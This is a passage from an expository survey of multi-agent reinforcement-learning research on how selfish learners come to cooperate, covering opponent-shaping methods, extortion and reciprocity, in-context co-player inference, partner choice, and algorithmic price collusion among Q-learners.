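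An ordinary Q-learner picks the action with the highest value. Here the actions are all the possible changes to a policy, which are too many to list. But for a small change Δ, V rises by approximately Δ times its gradient. If the agent subtracts a penalty of Δ²/(2α), which grows with the size of the change, its best choice is exactly α times the gradient. The update rule therefore gives the best small change without comparing the alternatives.

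For the prisoner's dilemma, Cooijmans and colleagues trained the network to estimate only the part of the sum that begins with the next pair of policies. The agent follows the naive gradient plus a correction from the network, so it still has the naive gradient to follow early in training, when the network's estimates are meaningless.

Looking further ahead helps in a simpler game with two stable outcomes. Both players prefer the same outcome, but neither can reach it alone. Naive learners go to whichever outcome is nearer. LOLA reached the better outcome from slightly more starting points than naive learners did. With γ above 0.9, Meta-Value Learning reached it from every starting point tested.

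### What LOLA and M-FOS assume

LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, so it is always wrong when two LOLA agents meet. Each agent also treats its own policy as fixed while the other learns. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. COLA makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, but still looks only one step ahead. In Meta-Value Learning, V uses the updates that the players actually make, including the agent's own.

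*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that also treats learning as a game and looks many steps ahead. It trains a "meta-policy" that takes the players' current behavior as input and outputs the agent's entire next policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error what works, so it needs no model of how the co-player learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them, while two M-FOS agents that train against each other come to reciprocate.

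M-FOS assumes that an agent can jump to any policy at every step. Cooijmans and colleagues object that such an agent no longer learns in the usual sense, since learning is gradual, and that M-FOS uses sudden changes to disrupt slower learners. Their own agent has to get its results through small improvements.

They ran the methods against one another with the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues (−1, −2, 0 and −3). Each figure is an average return per round.

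| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.56 | −2.02 |
| Meta-Value and naive | −0.55 | −2.00 |
| Meta-Value and LOLA | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Meta-Value and Meta-Value | −1.05 | −1.05 |

Two Meta-Value agents cooperate almost all the time. Against a naive learner, a Meta-Value agent comes close to the limit of extortion, where the naive learner always cooperates and the agent cooperates half the time. At that limit, the naive learner's return is −2, the same as under mutual defection, and the agent's is −0.5.

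The naive learner scored −2.02 against M-FOS, slightly below the payoff for mutual defection. Cooijmans and colleagues take this as a sign that M-FOS exploits the learning process, but the standard error is 0.06, so the figure alone is weak evidence. LOLA scored slightly higher than Meta-Value Learning when they played each other, so the method that looks further ahead does not always get the higher payoff.

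The method was also sensitive to how γ was set during training. The designers varied it at random so that the network would learn to distinguish policies more finely. When they fixed it at 0.95 instead, the agents ended in mutual defection.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

In these results, a method that extorts weaker learners cooperates with its equals, although nothing in its objective favours fairness. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a series of experiments. The payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when one player exploits the other. Each policy again consists of five probabilities, and the researchers compute every gradient exactly. A "learning-aware" agent maximises its total return over many episodes while its naive co-players keep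 updating their policies.

1. They first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners. The agents developed extortion policies, even when they began by always defecting.
2. They then had two of these extortioners train against each other. Both became cooperative.
3. Finally, they trained learning-aware agents in groups that also contained naive learners. Cooperation emerged among the learning-aware agents, including those that began by always defecting. In groups with no naive learners, the agents stayed in mutual defection.

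The running example suggests why two extortioners become more generous. Each agent faces a partner that cooperates two times in three after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. The agent can't shape that partner on a short timescale, so it does best by cooperating more, as a naive learner would. Both agents are in this position, so both cooperate more and the surplus grows.

In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent is under both pressures. Naive learners reward it for being responsive, which moves it from constant defection towards extortion. Other learning-aware agents punish greed, which moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Without naive learners the first pressure disappears, because no agent can observe another learning and discover that its own conduct makes a difference. The far-sighted agents therefore learn to cooperate only because there are short-sighted ones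 to exploit.

The same reasoning explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's current parameters. After one or two imagined steps, this learner still resembles the co-player, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent is under both pressures at once. After many steps the resemblance is gone. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, two LOLA agents no longer cooperated. They were trying to extort each other rather than defecting unconditionally, as one agent trained with 20 steps showed when it went on to extort a new naive learner. Adding the ordinary gradient, which takes the co-player as it is, improved the agents' returns.

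Meulemans and colleagues developed a learning rule called COALA-PG for games where nobody can compute exact gradients. It accounts for the effect of batching, which earlier methods had neglected. A naive co-player typically plays a batch of games in parallel before it updates. In a batch of 100 games, one of the agent's actions has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update changes the co-player's behaviour in all 100 games. COALA-PG credits the action with these later effects across the whole batch. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, so the signal for shaping the co-player's learning gets lost.

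The agent is a recurrent network that keeps its memory across several episodes. It has no access to its co-player's parameters and is not told whether the co-player is naive. Once trained, it can use this memory to adjust to a co-player without updating its parameters. Over five runs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, while the same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected.

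Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, the small orchard game in which Reciprocal Q-Augmentation's switch had made little difference. COALA-PG agents that trained in a mixed group zapped one another less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods. Naive learners did more of the cleaning than their COALA-PG partners but still earned more, on average, than naive learners paired with agents trained by the other methods.

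### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduce opponent shaping to a small change in an ordinary policy-gradient method. They assume that each player learns to maximise its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so it favours actions with higher values. An action's advantage is its action value minus the state value, which measures how much better the action is than what the player could expect in that state.

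Suppose a move by the co-player turned out well for the agent. The agent would like that move to become more frequent, so it wants the co-player to value it more highly. It can bring this about by choosing actions that benefit the co-player afterwards. If the move turned out badly, the agent should choose actions that hurt the co-player instead. To derive the formula, Duque and colleagues put the assumed choice rule into the agent's policy gradient, drop the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and collect everything that multiplies the agent's action at step t. The agent's ordinary advantage A¹ₜ then becomes

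A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

The sum runs over earlier steps k, and A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage at the current step. The sum is positive if things have gone well for the agent so far, and the agent then favours actions that are good for the co-player. If things have gone badly, the agent favours actions that are bad for the co-player.

If both players in the running example cooperate half the time and only the current round counts, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for the co-player, averaged over the co-player's moves. With βγ = 1, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 when the past sum is +1, and −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 when it is −1. So the agent learns to cooperate after good treatment and defect after bad treatment.

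Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term has the same general form, provided the policies' parameters meet a technical condition. They also prove that the term their own method adds is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't push agents away from one. LOLA and Meta-Value Learning lack this property.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played something close to tit for tat. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by an agent that always demanded everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards also cooperated with each other, but they never learned to retaliate when selfish PPO agents exploited them.

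The largest test was Commons Harvest, a seven-player game much like Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and the next best method averaged 0.94. Duque and colleagues tested the best of ten trained agents, as the contest rules required, so the score doesn't show how reliably the method works.

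Researchers have since applied the method to language models, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), and to a simulated economy in which agents decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). In the simulated economy, Advantage Alignment agents shared the costs and spent just enough when risk was rising, while PPO agents spent too much and did not coordinate.

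The same paper attributes part of the method's success to "a strong initial bias towards cooperative strategies", which comes from the way the agents estimate their advantages. If so, some of the cooperation comes from a bias in the update rule rather than from learning the benefits of reciprocity. Cooijmans and colleagues' complaint about agents that cooperate "for the wrong reasons" could then apply to a method from their own line of research.

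### Tit for tat between learning algorithms

If an agent's way of learning affects how others treat it, its owner faces a strategic choice between learning algorithms. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 draft by Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché for the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes the base game the agents play from a "learning game", in which each owner picks a learning algorithm and gets the long-run reward it earns. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms from which neither owner would gain by switching alone.

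Their proposal is tit for tat at this level. The owners agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of rewards. Each agent learns one policy that maximises this measure and another that minimises the co-player's reward. If an agent finds that its co-player has defected by not learning the cooperative policy, it uses the punishing policy for a limited time. The draft proves that this is a learning equilibrium with the best joint welfare, at least locally, when each agent can verify the other's learning and some conditions hold on how fast and accurately they learn.

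Agents usually can't verify each other's learning, so Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, use a statistical test instead. The agent fits two models to the co-player's actions. One assumes the co-player is learning to maximise joint welfare, and the other allows any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the co-player for one episode. Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which starts with finished policies, this one has to recognise a cooperative partner that is still learning and making mistakes.

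Pairs of these agents reached full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test and defects whenever it expects the defection to go unpunished. When the exploiter knew exactly how sensitive the test was, it ended up cooperating. When the owners had to choose the sensitivity without knowing each other's choice, the agent remained open to some exploitation. At the equilibrium of that choice, the agent averaged −1.23 a round over 4,000 rounds and its counterpart −1.08, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Both players also did badly when the agent punished a naive learner, because the learner kept defecting.

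This proposal puts the choice in a written rule, as the switching agents did. Its main contribution to this account is the idea that an agent can reward or punish another agent's learning as well as its moves. It requires the agents to know each other's rewards, and Clifton and Riché warn that owners might misreport theirs.

### Hidden parameters, large networks and weaker learners

In their basic forms, LOLA and Meta-Value Learning need the co-player's policy parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the co-player's behaviour. In Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could see the parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them. Agents that ignore colour would score 50%.

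Cooijmans and colleagues reply that their agent needs the parameters only during training, when a designer can simulate both players. The finished policy can then be deployed without further training. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the claim about where the choice lies. A finished policy of five probabilities chooses between cooperating and defecting much as the eight-value agent does, by looking up the last round. The meta-value explains why the policy has those probabilities but plays no part in decisions after training, so the account fits best while the agents are still learning.

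Large policies are a further obstacle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the meta-value network takes in five numbers for each player. If each policy were a small neural network with 10,000 parameters, the meta-value network would have to take in 20,000 numbers and learn how changes in any of them affect both players' future learning. Cooijmans and colleagues call scalability their method's main weakness and suggest describing a policy by its behaviour instead of its parameters.

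Later methods avoid much of this burden by not assigning explicit values to whole policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS for larger games. Advantage Alignment works with a transformer, a type of large neural network, and in a seven-player game, but it needs an estimate of the co-player's advantages, which requires some knowledge of the co-player's rewards. COALA-PG needs only what the agent observes. The methods that scale therefore support the idea that an agent should take its effect on others' learning into account, but they give less support to the claim that it must do so through a value function over policies.

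The hardest objection concerns the result in which the naive learner scores −2.00 and its co-player −0.55. An agent that cooperates only when its co-player can resist is not cooperative from its weaker partners' point of view. One can reply that the naive learner lost almost nothing, since it gets −1.99 against another naive learner, and that the naive learners in CleanUp-lite gained from being shaped. Owners can also protect themselves by deploying better learners, and Foerster and colleagues' figures suggest that this is in their interest.

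That protection isn't available to everyone. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

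## The choice inferred from how the co-player behaves

The opponent-shaping methods have special requirements: LOLA assumes a particular learning rule for its co-player, and COALA-PG trains far-sighted agents alongside naive learners that update on a faster timescale. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that an ordinary learner with a memory can learn to cooperate without either requirement, provided that it trains against varied co-players and has to work out from their behaviour which one it is facing.

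An agent that always meets the same partner can use one fixed strategy. If the partner could be almost anyone and the agent isn't told who it is, the agent earns more reward by adjusting to how the partner plays in the early rounds. Designers don't have to set a threshold for defection, as they did for the switching agents, or add concern for others to the reward. The agent also keeps adapting after training, whereas a trained Meta-Value policy is five fixed probabilities.

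### Learning within a game

Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. The network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed during a game. But a recurrent network updates its memory after every round, so its behaviour can change during the game in response to earlier rounds. The eight-value agent had to relearn its table slowly when its partner changed, whereas an agent that learns in context can adjust within a few rounds.

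The action values of such an agent depend on the whole history of the game, so they can encode a belief about the co-player. Suppose that half of co-players play grim trigger and the other half choose by coin toss every round. The payoffs are the usual 5, 4, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent has cooperated in all three rounds so far.

| What the co-player did | Probability of grim trigger | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
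|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated three times | 8/9 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Cooperated, defected, cooperated | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A grim-trigger player would certainly have cooperated three times, while a coin-tosser does so one time in eight, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of grim trigger. Cooperating is worth 8 against grim trigger and about 4.7 against a coin-tosser if the agent stops cooperating after the coin-tosser's first defection. Weighting these values by the probability of each co-player gives 7.6. In the second row, the co-player defected without provocation, which grim trigger never does, so the agent is facing a coin-tosser and should defect.

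Both players cooperated in the latest round of both histories. A memory-one agent has a single row for that outcome and must treat the two co-players alike. The agent with the longer memory can cooperate with one and defect against the other, and it needn't store the probability 8/9 as a separate number, as long as its action values come out right. (Recurrent agents do seem to form internal representations of their partners without any training objective for it, according to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025), which studied a fully cooperative game.)

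### The mixed pool and the two learning algorithms

Weis and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator −1. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" agent, a fixed memory-one player whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents received no information about which co-player they had.

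The experiments used two learning algorithms, each with a small recurrent network. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method. Apart from its memory, an A2C agent is a naive learner, the kind that usually ends up in mutual defection.

The other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. Its network is a sequence model, which learns to predict what comes next in a game: the agent's own action, the outcome and the reward. Before the agent plays at all, the model learns from 200,000 games between random tabular players. During play, the agent uses the model as a simulator. For each action it could take, it simulates the next 15 rounds and averages the rewards to get an estimated action value Q̂. It then chooses with probability

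π(a | h) = p(a | h) × exp(β × Q̂(h, a)) / Z

where h is the history of the game, p(a | h) is the probability that the model gives to the agent's own action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the values change the prediction. Weis and colleagues set it at 0.01. If the model gives both actions a probability of 50% and cooperating is worth 10 more, the agent cooperates with a probability of only 52.5%.

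These small improvements accumulate over 30 phases. In each phase, the agent collects 20,000 games and adds them to its data, and a fresh model learns from all the data so far. Each new model therefore learns partly from behaviour that the values have already improved, and the next phase improves it further. The belief about the co-player affects Q̂ through the simulation. After a history full of unprovoked defections, the simulated co-player defects too, which lowers Q̂ for cooperating.

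An agent that learns to predict its own changing behaviour might never settle. Weis and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the learning process has at least one resting point, where no small change to any agent's model would improve its predictions. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agents cooperate there.

In the experiments, learning agents in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. The results were averaged over 10 random seeds (separate runs with different random starting conditions).

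The tabular players can't have taught the agents this directly, since few of them are worth cooperating with. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If a tabular player responds only to the agent's last move, then, ignoring discounting, the agent gains by cooperating only if that player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Two probabilities drawn at random satisfy this one time in eight. Partway through training, the agents defected heavily once they had identified a tabular player unlike tit for tat. Against each other, they tried extortion at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

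### From best reply to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result by the same route from extortion to cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had described, except that in-context learning replaces the naive learner's updates. They tested each step in this route separately with PPI agents.

1. They trained an agent against tabular players only. Facing a particular fixed strategy, it found the best response within the game.
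2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the newcomer learned to exploit this. It extorted the frozen agent, drawing it into cooperation on unequal terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

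In the mixed pool, the same agent learns quickly within each game, which makes it open to extortion, and slowly through updates to its weights, which lets it discover how to extort others. Playing against the tabular players preserves its ability to adapt within a game, because an agent that stopped adapting would do badly against them.

The evidence for this chain of steps is weaker for A2C. The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI exploiter, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect a complex adversarial strategy rather than ordinary extortion. When two A2C extortioners met, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. This matters because A2C is a better test than PPI of the claim that no special machinery is needed, since PPI includes a simulator and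 a planning step.

### Removing the variety, or the uncertainty

In one ablation (an experiment that removes one component), Weis and colleagues removed the tabular players, so learning agents played only each other. In another, they kept the mixed pool but told the agent at the start of each game whom it was facing. The label for a tabular player specified its full strategy, while all learning agents shared one blank label. Both changes led to mutual defection with both algorithms.

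The theory predicts the collapse without varied co-players, but the PPI test doesn't isolate the effect of the training partners, because the researchers also replaced the model's initial data with random moves. The collapse with labels is more surprising, since one might expect more information to help an agent. Weis and colleagues reason that an agent that can read its co-player's strategy from a label doesn't need to infer it during the game, so it never develops the in-context adaptation that would let another agent shape it. Without the pressure of being shaped, both agents keep defecting.

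Another way to read the same result is that the label separates the two kinds of game. Once an agent knows that its co-player is another learner, it can keep one policy for learners and another for everyone else, and what it learns from the tabular players need not affect how it treats learners. Its games against learners then amount to training without the mixed pool, and that training had already ended in defection. Uncertainty about the co-player is essential in both readings. They differ over whether the label stops the agent from learning to adapt at all or only from adapting to other learners.

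### Choosing partners by their record

An agent could also infer what a co-player is like before their game begins, from how the co-player treated others. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) began a line of research on this. In every round, each agent sees every other agent's last move and picks a partner, which can't refuse. The agents are selfish deep Q-learners, with one network for choosing partners and another for playing. They get no reward for the choice itself.

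With random pairing, these agents learned to always defect. When they could choose their partners, they passed through four phases. At first they defected, since they had not yet learned to choose well and a good record brought no benefit. By about 2,500 episodes they could pick out cooperators and exploited them. From about 5,000 episodes the chosen agents began to retaliate against partners with a bad record, so exploitation became less rewarding. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit for tat.

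A record of one move doesn't include the reason for it. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector, the punishment is recorded as a defection, and others then choose that agent less often. In the third phase, unconditional cooperators could therefore earn more than the agents whose retaliation protected them.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) asked how much agents need to see of one another to cooperate. When each agent remembered only the last move that each other agent had made against it, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when the chosen partner, as well as the chooser, updated its values for selecting partners. Adding one randomly selected observer to each game raised mutual cooperation above 90% among 30 agents. Among 50 agents, it was about 85% with one observer and above 90% with two.

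The agents in the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues also had only direct experience, but they cooperated, probably because they had more of it. They spent 100 consecutive rounds with one partner and could draw on all of them, while the agents here kept only one move per partner, which might be out of date by the next meeting. Without observers, the agents here also tended to stay with partners they knew, choosing an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 when observers were present. This made them vulnerable when a familiar partner changed its strategy.

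Partner choice also works when agents can build and cut their own ties. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025), 100 agents started out all linked to one another. They learned to drop defectors and keep cooperators, tit for tat then spread, and the population reached full cooperation. Under random matching, mutual defection took over. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents with longer memories learned to avoid uncooperative neighbours, but their training used the average payoffs of the whole population as well as their own experience.

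### When identity gets in the way

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) reports a result that looks much like that of the labelling experiment. Son and colleagues first placed 32 deep Q-learners on fixed networks, where each played randomly assigned neighbours. Mutual defection was more common in denser networks and in those with shorter paths between agents. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row. Son and colleagues compare this to a lower discount factor, because the benefit of cooperating with a retaliator becomes less certain. For networks with the same average number of neighbours, they suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short.

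Son and colleagues then let the agents choose partners from the whole population and varied what they knew about each other. An agent saw the last 1, 5 or 10 moves of each possible partner, with or without a code number that identified it. Without the code, the final level of cooperation didn't differ significantly between the three record lengths, but cooperation spread more slowly with longer records because they helped defectors tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators. With the code, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters when agents saw only one past move. It was above 50% when they saw 5 or 10, and the effect of identity was no longer significant.

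Their explanation is that a defector has less to learn than a cooperator. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it mostly plays the partner it picks and only has to learn to exploit that one. Many agents choose a cooperator, so if it responds to identities rather than behaviour, it has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately, which takes longer. A longer record reduces this imbalance because the agent can rely on one general rule about how partners behave.

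This is a different mechanism from the one that Weis and colleagues propose, and neither carries over well to the other experiment. Nobody chose partners in the mixed pool, so cooperators didn't have more co-players than defectors did. The agents there could also see the whole history of the game, yet the label still destroyed cooperation. In the partner-choice experiment, by contrast, seeing five past moves was enough to make the effect of identity statistically insignificant. Conversely, an agent that sees one past move has very little history to learn from within a game, so the loss of in-context learning can't explain much of the drop that Son and colleagues found.

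The two kinds of label also differ in what they reveal, since a tabular player's label revealed its strategy at once, while an agent has to learn from experience how the player with a given code number behaves. Knowing a partner's identity doesn't always harm cooperation. Leung and colleagues' agents used identity to look up a partner's last known move, and they cooperated as long as they had enough observations. But each agent chose between cooperating and defecting from a table of four action values, which depended on that move and not on the partner's identity.

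### A small game and a chosen mix

Weis and colleagues tested their idea in only one game, with two players, two actions and fixed payoffs. This is limited evidence for a claim about inferring what a co-player is like. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) points out that even small changes in noise, payoffs or what players can observe call for different strategies.

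The researchers also chose the training mix, in which every tabular player had a memory of one round and learners met tabular players exactly half the time. The only other mix they report had no tabular players, so it is unclear how much variety an agent needs or whether agents would still cooperate if learners were rare. For each A2C experiment, they searched over settings such as the learning rate and reported the best-performing combination, so a less carefully tuned A2C agent might not cooperate.

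They present their method as a scalable path to cooperation because large sequence models already learn in context and train on varied data. That is a reasonable conjecture, but they tested no large model, and their own network had only 128 units in its recurrent layer. Size could matter even in this game, which always lasted 100 rounds. They treat that length as effectively endless for networks this small, but a larger model might learn to count the rounds and would then have a reason to defect in the last one.

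## Is learned cooperation a strategy or a by-product of learning?

Two selfish learners may cooperate because each has learned that the other will punish defection. Their high payoffs may instead result from how they explore and update their estimates, without either having learned to punish. Economists have done much of the research on this question because they want to know whether pricing programs can form a cartel by themselves. In their experiments, firms cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting a rival.

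Whether cooperation is a strategy or a by-product of learning affects how one should read a value function. The values in the win-stay, lose-shift table reflect how the partner would respond to a defection, so the table encodes a conditional choice. If cooperation is only a by-product, cooperating may still have the higher value, but only because the agent's estimate for defecting is wrong. It would then be a mistake to infer from the higher value that the agent expects punishment.

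### The forced price cut

High prices alone are weak evidence of punishment. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners in a simulated market held back output, which raises prices, and that they held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to later profits. Threats of punishment cannot work under those conditions. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites this result as a reason to examine the agents' strategies as well as their prices.

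In the main experiment, two Q-learners sell similar products and simultaneously choose their prices from a list of 15. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.9. An agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 action values. The discount factor is 0.95. The agents choose at random at first and gradually explore less. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any row for 100,000 periods.

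Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, running 1,000 sessions of each, and average profits ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Further tests used conditions where punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit figure dropped to 16%, but rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list would alone produce 12%. Agents without memory also earned only slightly more than rounding would explain.

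In the best-known part of the study, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period, to whatever price would earn it the most in that period, while the other agent followed its learned strategy. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent typically responded by cutting its price 13%, to about 1.54. The price war usually ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both agents then charged even less before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

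In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) used a simpler market in which two firms take turns setting a price and each responds only to the rival's current one. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these reached the highest possible joint profit. In those 241 runs, Klein forced one firm to cut its price. The resulting price war cost that firm more than it had gained from the cut, and the price later jumped back to the monopoly level.

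The algorithm that produced apparent punishment in the small market almost never reached an equilibrium when there were 25 possible prices, yet average profits stayed above the benchmark. Prices usually fell step by step until one firm, always the same one, raised its price sharply and the decline began again. The other firm profited from this without ever bearing the cost of the increase.

### How agents cooperate without memory

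An agent without memory has only two action values, so it can't retaliate. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that two such Q-learners can cooperate most of the time if the benefit of cooperation is large enough.

In their game, each player has two dollars and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. Contributing costs a player 2 − g and brings the other player g, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for any g in this range. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the simulated agents settled on defection when g was low and mostly cooperated when g was high, with brief, irregular spells of defection.

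The payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 are the case g = 1.6 on a different scale, so they can serve as an example. Setting γ to 0 keeps the numbers simple by making each value a running average of payoffs. The learning rate is 0.1. Agents A and B both start with values of 4 for cooperating and 3.95 for defecting. In round 1, A defects as an experiment.

| Round | A's move, B's move | A's values afterwards (C / D) | B's values afterwards (C / D) |
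|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 4.00 / 4.06 | 3.60 / 3.95 |
| 2 | D, D | 4.00 / 3.75 | 3.60 / 3.66 |
| 3 | C, D | 3.60 / 3.75 | 3.60 / 3.79 |
| 4 | D, D | 3.60 / 3.47 | 3.60 / 3.51 |
| 5 | C, C | 3.64 / 3.47 | 3.64 / 3.51 |

A earns 5 from its experiment, which raises its value for defecting above 4. B earns 0 by cooperating, so its value for cooperating drops to 3.6. Both agents now prefer to defect, and in round 2 they get 1 each. After round 4, both values for defecting are below 3.6, and both agents return to cooperating in the same round. Their values for cooperating then rise back towards 4, while those for defecting stay near 3.5 until new experiments raise them.

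B defects in round 2 because its value for cooperating has just fallen. The defection looks like retaliation, but B has no record of what A did.

The agents keep cooperating because they underestimate what defecting on a cooperator earns. The payoff is 5, but when one agent defects the other often does too, so their estimates for defecting end up well below that. An agent rarely cooperates while the other defects, so its estimate for cooperating stays fairly close to the payoff from mutual cooperation. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each payoff depends on both moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link "spontaneous coupling".

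To analyse the process, they use differential equations that describe learning when updates are small and frequent. If both agents start with the same values, a lasting cooperative state exists only if the exploration rate satisfies

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The fraction under the root is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. With the running payoffs it is 1/4, so the exploration rate must be below 1/2. At a rate of 0.1, the equations imply that the agents prefer cooperation about 98% of the time. The discount factor does not appear in the condition, so this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on patience, whereas cooperation sustained by punishment would.

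Mutual defection is also stable in this model. Below the threshold, the agents' starting values determine which of the two stable outcomes they reach, and above it, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. If the agents start with different values, the system is chaotic, but the predicted share of cooperation still fits the simulations reasonably well.

These results seem to conflict with the near-competitive prices that Calvano and colleagues found for agents without memory. The exploration schedule may explain the difference. Their agents begin by choosing at random. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, that much exploration is far above the threshold and leads to defection. When exploration later fades, the agents are already defecting, and that state remains stable. This is only a conjecture, because the pricing game has more actions than the prisoner's dilemma.

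### Update rules and exploration schedules

An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the move it just made. At an exploration rate of 0.1, it makes its preferred move in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, so it updates the preferred move's value 19 times as often. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute coupling to this imbalance. They prove that an agent that updates all its values at the same rate learns to play a dominant action (one that is best whatever the others do), if one exists and the others keep trying all their moves.

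One way to do this is to update both values after every round, using what the move the agent didn't choose would have earned against the co-player's actual move. In the running example, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the co-player does, so its value ends up higher and cooperation disappears.

Banchio and Mantegazza report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found this contrast in simulated price competition. Agents that updated only their value estimate for the price they had charged kept prices high, while agents that updated their estimates for every price became competitive. These agents gave no weight to later profits, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain the high prices.

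In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues replied that the agents in that study explore mechanically, whereas those in the earlier work explore at random. They maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, even if they update only their value estimate for the price they charged. This doesn't fully answer Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also explore at random.

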